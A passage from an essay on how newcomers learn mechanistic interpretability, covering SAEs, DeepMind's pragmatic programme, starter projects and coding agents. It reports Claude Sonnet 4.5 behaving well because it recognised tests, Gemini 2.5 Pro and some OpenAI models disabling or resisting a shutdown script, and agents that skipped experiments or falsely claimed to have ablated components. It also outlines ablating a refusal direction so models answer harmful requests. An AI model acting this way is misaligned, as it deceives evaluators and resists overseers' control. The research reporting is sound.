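The same review estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people were working full-time on this kind of research. It listed 43 papers and posts, 12 of which Nanda had co-written. Judging by their titles, many fit patterns familiar from the circuit literature. Some applied SAEs to another kind of model, such as image generators or models that handle both pictures and text. Others proposed a new version of the method, and there were also corrections and benchmarks, as there had been for IOI. But titles are a poor guide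 to how much anyone learned from a paper.

In September 2025, Nanda wrote that the field was at the tail end of a "fad" of incremental SAE research. He meant papers, including some of his own, that made small improvements to the method, applied SAEs to something for the first time, or tested them on a chosen task. He thought these papers had made sense when SAEs might still have transformed the field and each paper taught researchers something, but that this was no longer true.

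He therefore objected to another SAE paper much as he objected to another circuit. He did not want people to start from the question "what if we used SAEs for X?" But he exempted research that used SAEs as one tool in a larger investigation or as a baseline for other methods. He still encouraged substantially different ways to build dictionaries and attempts to fix known faults. One such attempt, Matryoshka SAEs, made a fairly small change to the training objective. According to Smith and colleagues, this led to substantial progress on the problem of one dictionary entry representing part of what another should represent.

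People who still favour SAEs have a good argument for using them when nobody knows what to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, whereas an SAE can point researchers to something they had not thought to label. Two of Nanda's trainees, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, were studying why models make up facts when they came across SAE entries they had not set out to find, which seemed to track whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. When they changed the strength of these entries, the model invented answers where it would have admitted ignorance, or claimed ignorance about questions it could answer.

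Nanda gave 80,000 Hours another example in July 2025, from Anthropic's auditing game. A team with SAEs won so quickly that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues then formed their own team and did less well with the same tools, so SAEs can't have been the only reason for the win.

The evidence for SAEs as detectors is weaker but not entirely negative. DeepMind's December 2025 post cites a study in which SAEs were better than other methods at spotting personal information, though they did worse when the data was only in English. On the whole, SAEs have been more useful for suggesting ideas than for detecting something a researcher can already define. Suggesting ideas is a much smaller use than the one that justified so many SAE papers.

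### Graphs, reasoning models and planted behaviour

Attribution graphs kept the hope of finding better parts for circuits. They depend on transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts what an MLP layer will do with it. If $x$ is the input to the layer, training minimises

$$\Big\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

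where the $f_i$ are again the strengths and the $d_i$ the dictionary entries. A researcher can then put the transcoder in place of the MLP and follow a calculation from one entry to the next. To take invented numbers, suppose an entry has a strength of 4 and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the input of a later entry. The graph then has a connection of weight 2 between them. Whatever the transcoder fails to predict goes into an error term, so a tidy graph may leave out much of what the model did.

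Anthropic used graphs like these to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along separate paths, one for the size of the sum and one for its last digit. In 2025, Nanda thought the method still had plenty to offer. It also became very easy to try, because the website Neuronpedia lets anyone generate a graph for a small Gemma model in a browser. This takes even less work than patching GPT-2 Small in a notebook, and people face the same temptation to write up results for just one more prompt.

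Reasoning models are harder to study. They generate hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering, each chosen partly at random, so a patch at one position may change the rest of the text. Two other trainees, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model checked its earlier work. But when given the word "Wait", the ordinary model continued reasonably well.

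They guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack but didn't know when to. To test this, they let the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. These newcomers had no published answer to copy, and their test could have shown that their central claim was wrong.

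Researchers have also trained particular behaviours into models for auditing games and for projects that beginners can do at home, such as finding a secret word. But DeepMind's team pointed out that some solutions to Anthropic's auditing game were clever searches through training data that contained obviously suspicious documents, and doubted that this would uncover a real hidden goal.

### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

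By late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up its aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. That summer Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being "an incredibly big deal" and now saw a high chance of it being "a medium big deal". In December the team asked other researchers to make the same change. It advised them to start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, which it calls a North Star. They would then find a proxy task, a smaller problem on today's models that gives a clear result, and try the simplest methods first.

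The team's main example came from Anthropic. When researchers there ran their usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. They found that the model was behaving well because it had become much better at recognising tests. They then ran it on two prompts, only one of which looked like a test, and took the difference between the activations. Subtracting this difference, known as a steering vector, from the model's activations made it less likely to treat situations as tests, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts.

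In another case the team explained a model's behaviour from its chain of thought and a change to the prompt, without needing its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority, though the behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When they stated that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. Palisade, another research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even then, so the explanation does not cover every model.

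Others outside DeepMind also took this approach. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) treats it as its own research area and names Lee Sharkey, who had published Apollo's list, among the people associated with it.

One critic of the programme, commenting on DeepMind's post, argued that thinking about impact steers people away from important science, because nobody can say in advance what a breakthrough will be good for. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have explained how their theories would change the world before thinking of them. The DeepMind team accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries, and said its members disagreed about how much of it there should be. But the team expected too many researchers to choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, attacks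 the practice of judging interpretability by a chosen measure of usefulness.

Such a measure can mislead. DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test full of such statements but miss a model that lies without writing them. Researchers who worked to improve that score would be repeating the mistake they made with SAEs, when they spent months improving reconstruction without knowing whether it mattered.

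### Larger models and the streetlight

The history of SAEs is good evidence that larger models don't remove streetlight bias. Researchers trained dictionaries on models far bigger than GPT-2 Small, and still chose to improve a number that was easy to measure. Each new method also brings its own convenient projects. Once someone has published a dictionary for a model, beginners can look up an entry in minutes, just as they could once load GPT-2 Small and patch a head. According to *What I Would Do If I Wasn't at ARC Evals*, written during the first wave of starter projects, the supply of concrete project ideas and teaching material was one of the main reasons interpretability had become so popular. Apollo's list and Neuronpedia played the same role for SAEs.

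Convenience affects the choice of model too. In early 2025, Nanda encouraged applicants to study reasoning models and mentioned that one with only 1.5 billion parameters would be quite tractable. In 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used sparse features to study the old IOI task in GPT-2 Small.

An easy problem can still be a good choice if somebody needs the answer. Anthropic's steering vector was one of the simplest interpretability methods, but Anthropic needed to know whether its safety tests still worked. Since 2022, models had begun to do things worth investigating for their own sake, such as reasoning about whether they were being tested, which GPT-2 Small never did.

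Stricter comparison with simpler methods probably did more to limit repetition than model size did. Researchers who found a circuit in 2023 rarely had to show that it let them do something they couldn't do by simpler means. The SAE studies tested for this, and within about a year and a half of Anthropic's first big SAE result, the method's largest supporters were cutting back their work on it. Nanda took longer to give up on toy models and IOI-style circuits, partly because nobody had a comparable test for them.

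DeepMind's team no longer considers toy models, GPT-2 Small or models with planted behaviour good places for open-ended exploration, because researchers may end up studying quirks that don't carry over. It still allows projects on them if there is a convincing reason. This rule would probably have excluded the modular addition study in 2023, yet that study helped researchers recognise the circular number patterns in GPT-J. Others have kept working on very small networks. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, even smaller than the original toy models. These models are uninterpreted, so a beginner can't look up the answers.

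### Circuit skills in the newer work

Anthropic's steering vector is based on comparing two prompts that differ in one respect, an idea already familiar to people who learned on IOI. Attribution graphs rely on another circuit-era habit, tracing an output back through the components that contributed to it. Researchers still have to be careful when they remove a component, because self-repair happens in large models too. DeepMind lists self-repair among the obstacles to understanding these models fully.

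A technique similar to patching has also been used in fine-tuning. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom DeepMind's team supervised through MATS, wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading clue that appeared in every training example. They couldn't remove the clue from the data, so they removed the matching directions from the model's activations during training, as a researcher studying a circuit would do to find out what those directions did. In some cases, this kept models from picking up harmful behaviour.

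Linear probes, which performed best in the harmful-request study, are older than mechanistic interpretability. But the Othello projects gave many newcomers practice with them, and taught them that a probe can fail because its labels are wrong. This had happened when researchers labeled pieces as black or white instead of "mine" or "theirs". Smith and colleagues had to find a similar fault in their own data before they could trust their results.

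DeepMind's team believes that the scientific habits carry over as well. It compares designing a good patching experiment to choosing the smallest prompt edit that would separate two explanations. This is plausible, but the team is judging its own members, who are exceptionally able and have learned a great deal since they studied their first circuit. It did not compare them with good researchers from other fields. The Gemini investigation needed only careful reading and a few well-chosen prompts, so someone who had never patched an attention head could have done it.

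## What should a newcomer start with now?

Nanda no longer recommends much of his original list. His current advice for newcomers is in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). He calls the guide highly opinionated and admits that many of its links are to his own work.

### Nanda's three stages

Nanda's schedule is at most a month of basics, two to four weeks of throwaway projects, then sprints of one to two weeks. He assumes newcomers know some Python and machine learning. In the first month, he wants them to code a small transformer from scratch and learn four techniques well enough to use on GPT-2 Small: activation patching, linear probes, using a pre-trained SAE, and finding the text that most strongly activates part of a model. In one exercise, a language model writes 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The learner subtracts the average activation on the sad prompts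 from the average on the happy ones, then adds the difference to GPT-2's residual stream as it generates text, which should become happier if her code is right.

Nanda sets a time limit on learning the basics because he doesn't expect anyone to feel finished with them. He says academically minded people often make the mistake of reading papers for months before writing any code.

For the throwaway projects, Nanda suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and says it's fine to pick another problem after two or three dead ends. After each project, the learner should spend at least an hour working out what went wrong and what she would do differently.

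In the third stage, the sprints, she starts generating her own ideas, at least 20 at a time, and checking whether anyone has already tried them. She also compares her methods with simpler ones and writes up the sprints that succeed.

Novelty doesn't matter in the throwaway stage. When a beginner asked Nanda how to tell whether a question was new or its answer already obvious, he said this was a matter of research taste and recommended "just not caring" at first. Novelty begins to matter in the third stage, when he also wants people to avoid old fads.

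This rule settles much of the dispute about repetition. An unpublished three-day replication wastes no reader's time, and the learner loses only three days if it teaches her less than she hoped. On Nanda's schedule, she would also spend at most about two months on basics and exercises before she had to consider whether her problem was worth solving.

But the rule works only if people keep their exercises private, and the same guide gives them reasons to publish. Nanda calls good public work a newcomer's best credential, and he thinks people overestimate how good a result must be for a workshop paper. A job applicant with three finished replications will be tempted to publish them. The rule also depends on throwaway projects making people better at original research, which critics doubt and nobody has properly tested.

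### Newer starter projects

The guide's suggested projects mostly use language models that people can chat with. One is to replicate and extend a study of refusal, which found that chat models decline harmful requests largely by means of a single direction in their activations. To find this direction, a researcher subtracts the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, then scales the result to length 1. If $r$ is the direction and $x$ an activation, she can remove it with

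$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

As an invented example, suppose $x$ is (5, 2) and $r$ is (0.6, 0.8). The strength of $x$ along $r$ is 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. Subtracting 4.6 times $r$ from $x$ leaves (2.24, −1.68), which has zero strength along $r$. When researchers do this throughout a chat model, it answers many requests it would otherwise refuse, and when they add $r$ instead, it refuses harmless requests.

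Another project uses linear probes that separate true statements from false ones. Nanda suggests training them on a more modern model and trying to break them. For example, a learner could train a probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about arithmetic.

Nanda also recommends that a learner try to discover, by any method she likes, a secret word trained into a model. She can also study a reasoning model's chain of thought by deleting a sentence, letting the model continue from that point, and measuring how often its final answer changes. Nanda co-wrote research behind the refusal, secret-word and reasoning projects, so his new list reflects his own interests, as the old one did.

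The table compares a replication of the modular addition study with a search for the refusal direction in a model the original researchers did not test.

| | Modular addition | Refusal in a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A free notebook is enough to train the network | A free notebook can run a small chat model; a larger one may need a rented graphics processor |
| Checkable answer | The published formula, though a new network may use different frequencies | The change in how often the model refuses, but no published figure to match |
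| Skills practised | Reading weights, using trigonometry, tracking how a network learns | Writing prompts, editing activations, designing controls |
| Relevance | Grokking, and some clues to how language models represent numbers | A safety behaviour in models people use |

Modular addition is better for testing an explanation, because a learner can compare the formula with individual neurons. In the refusal project, she can count refusals and still misunderstand why the number changed. Her edit may have damaged the model so badly that it can no longer process the request properly. She should check that the model still answers ordinary questions, and that adding a random vector of the same length doesn't have the same effect as adding the refusal direction. Nanda cites researchers who thought a method for making models forget information relied on a meaningful vector. Others later found that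 a random vector worked just as well.

For most beginners, the refusal project is now the better choice. It needs only slightly more resources, gives feedback almost as quickly, and makes them think about controls. Modular addition is still a good exercise for someone who finds it hard to read weights. The refusal project can also become repetitive. Nanda points out that applying the method to another model is easy because the learner can reuse the original prompts, whereas applying it to another concept is harder. Once many models have been studied this way, finding a refusal direction in one more would probably teach researchers no more than finding yet another circuit in GPT-2 Small.

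### Bau Lab's monthly puzzles

David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University still offers the older kind of problem. On its *Mech Interp Puzzles* page, the lab releases small networks trained on artificial tasks and asks people to work out their algorithms. Similar monthly challenges at ARENA inspired the series. In the April 2026 puzzle, *Max of List*, the networks find the largest number in a list. The easier network has a single attention layer and handles numbers from 0 to 9. The harder one reads numbers up to 99 as two separate digits, so it has to combine the digits before comparing numbers. The lab took a break from June to August and planned to return in September.

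In Bau Lab's May puzzle, *Count Unique Tokens*, solvers had to explain how a network counts the different symbols in a list of ten. For example, the list "b a h c a h b b c a" contains four. The network has two attention layers, no MLPs, and only 9,600 parameters.

According to Enouen's *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, the network divides the ten symbols into four groups and uses a different attention head in the second layer to count each group, whereas a person would probably write one rule and apply it to every symbol. One head counts b, another counts f, a third counts a, d, g and h, and the last counts c, e, i and j. In the example, the first head adds 1 for b, the third adds 2 for a and h, and the last adds 1 for c.

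The last head does this indirectly. It normally attends to a marker at the start of the list, which pushes the answer towards a low number. Each symbol from its group weakens that attention, lowering the attention score from 19.2 with none present to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 with one, two, three and four. This weakens the push towards a low number, so the predicted count rises.

To test the division, Enouen replaced each second-layer head's output with its average. Accuracy fell to 0% on lists containing that head's symbols and stayed at 100% on lists without them. This is strong evidence for which head handles which symbols, but weaker evidence for how each head counts. Enouen tested the counting methods further, for example by forcing heads to attend only where they should under the explanation.

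Casper had complained that people could guess the answers to toy problems, but nobody would guess this puzzle's answer from the task, so it is good practice at exploration. It is much less useful as research, because the division into these particular groups may well be an accident of one training run. Bau Lab sensibly presents the puzzles as challenges with a monthly deadline. It also tells solvers to do rough work in one notebook and submit a clean one that explains their reasoning, so they practise writing for a reader.

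Bau Lab (2026) also has students work on large language models. Its spring 2026 course put computer science students in teams with a mentor and a doctoral student from another field. The teams studied how the models represent concepts from that field, and aimed for publishable papers. Bau Lab and Nanda therefore disagree less than their choice of problems suggests. Both want research on real models, but Bau Lab still considers toy networks worth solving for practice.

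Competitions are another source of problems without a published answer. Entrants in the 2026 AIMO Interpretability Challenge receive pairs of models and have to identify which one in each pair is robust. The challenge has a separate track for small models and ranks entries by accuracy on pairs held back for the final test.

### What coding agents change

In 2022, a notebook that reproduced the IOI circuit was reasonable evidence that its author could write and debug an interpretability experiment. AI agents can now do much of that work, so the same notebook is weaker evidence that the person submitting it has those skills.

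In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, researchers gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to explain what each one did. It used an average of 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations appeared competitive with those of human experts. The agent also exposed a weakness in one published account, which had labelled a head in another small model a "previous token" head. When the team tested that head on 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

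However, Claude could also list the IOI heads and their functions from memory. To find out how much this helped, the researchers mixed randomly shuffled numbers into the agent's experimental results. Its accuracy hardly fell until the shuffled numbers made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent may have detected the real pattern despite the noise, or it may have relied partly on memory.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested language model agents on 84 small networks rather than famous circuits. The networks' mechanisms were known from the programs used to create them. The agents received each circuit and had to explain it. The best agent described the network's task correctly in 83% of cases, and another chose the right category for 79% of components.

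The agents were worse at testing their explanations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Khan and colleagues gave Claude 31 tasks without a fixed procedure, it changed the network's activations to test its explanation in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it guessed the task from examples without loading the network. It still identified the task as often as the agent that had to follow the full procedure, so a correct answer didn't guarantee that the agent had done the experiment.

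For a circuit that adds three numbers in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, human judges rated Claude's descriptions correct for eight of ten components, GPT-5.4's for six and Gemini 3.1 Pro's for one. Gemini often described signals as causes of the right answer when they merely accompanied it. Better models and software will probably fix many of the coding errors. Agents that skip the decisive test are a bigger problem for a beginner, because the finished work can look as convincing as if the test had been run.

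In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten replications by agents, ten open-ended projects by agents and ten sets of code from human researchers. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility. Some problems were small, such as a missing software package, and the human code had them too. But in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, co-author Chenhao Tan described agents that claimed to have removed components when their code showed they had not.

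Even people in a mentored programme can take a while to notice such problems. *The serious people are in War Mode* was written by someone who attended MATS from January to March 2026 and realised only late in the programme that the faults in Claude's work were consistent, not occasional.

This is a good reason to follow Nanda's advice on learning. He wants newcomers to use AI models heavily as tutors, but tells them not to copy code from a model into ARENA's exercises. Someone learning a new software library should first try to write the code herself and ask for help when she gets stuck. In real research he expects people to use AI coding tools, and he credits better models with part of a striking improvement among his own trainees. But if AI wrote most of the code for an important experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publishing. He gave this advice in September 2025 and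 expected the part about AI models to go out of date quickly.

Some mentors have changed what they look for in a replication. Aryaman, a doctoral student at Stanford who supervises newcomers, asks applicants to reproduce one published result in a short notebook. They may use GPT-2 and let AI write the code, and a negative result is acceptable. He cares more about which result they chose to investigate, so the exercise has become a test of their research taste.

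An unsolved puzzle can still show technical skill. Jane Street told readers that anyone who solved its public puzzle had a decent chance of fitting in at the firm. Its network gave an output of 0 for almost every input, and its designers had blocked the usual methods of searching for a different output. The student in the firm's account began by noticing a pattern in the last layers. For a whole number $v$ and a stored number $x$, they computed

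$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-x+1)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. If $v$ equals $x$, the result is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If $v$ is two larger, it is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0, and it is also 0 for every other whole number. The network was checking whether 16 numbers matched a stored list. Once someone publishes a full solution, of course, the puzzle has the same weakness as the IOI circuit.

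### Four weeks without a mentor

Suppose someone knows Python, has trained a few small neural networks, and has four weeks free but no mentor. If she isn't sure she would enjoy interpretability, she should first spend a weekend on a small project. Nanda thinks she would find out more that way than by reading papers. Four weeks is too short for his full schedule, so she has to shorten the basics and do only a few short projects.

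A newcomer could spend the first week coding a transformer, doing the exercise with happy and sad prompts, and patching the heads of GPT-2 Small on IOI prompts. She should write this code by hand and record her guess about what each head does before looking up its published label.

In the second week, she could spend three days on the easier network in Bau Lab's April puzzle, without reading anyone's solution, and two days finding a refusal direction in a small chat model. If she can't make the model refuse less often, she should check the format of her prompts. Nanda warns that the wrong chat format can make a model slightly worse without causing an obvious error.

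By the third week she needs a question whose answer she can't look up. For example, does the direction that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests also make it say when it doesn't know something? She could give the model 100 harmful requests and 100 questions about invented people, count how often it refuses the requests and how often it says it doesn't know the people, then remove the refusal direction and repeat the test. If refusals fall from 90 to 5 while admissions of ignorance stay near 60, the model probably uses a separate mechanism for ignorance. If both fall sharply, the direction may affect declining in general, or removing it may have made the model more likely to answer anything. Before she runs the experiment, she should write down her prediction and think of a way to tell these explanations apart.

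The fourth week is a short sprint. If she has made progress on the question about ignorance, she should continue with it. Otherwise she could try a model with a secret word, where she can check her answer for certain. A coding agent can now speed up her work, but she should read its code, confirm that each test actually ran, and write the main experiment again herself. She should keep the last two days for a write-up that includes failed attempts and some randomly chosen examples. The write-up would also give her a good reason to contact a possible mentor. Nanda recommends emailing the first author of a relevant paper instead of a famous senior researcher, and starting with a small request such as a conversation about the work.

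A newcomer may be ready to stop practising on solved problems before the third week. One sign is that she can predict most of a replication's results before running it. Another is that when a number looks wrong, she can find the mistake by testing her own code rather than checking the published figure. She should certainly stop if she notices she is choosing the next replication because she knows it will work.

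If a newcomer's own experiment finds nothing and she can't tell whether the idea or the code is at fault, she could replicate the one step she doesn't trust. That should take a day or two. She doesn't need to reproduce another whole circuit.
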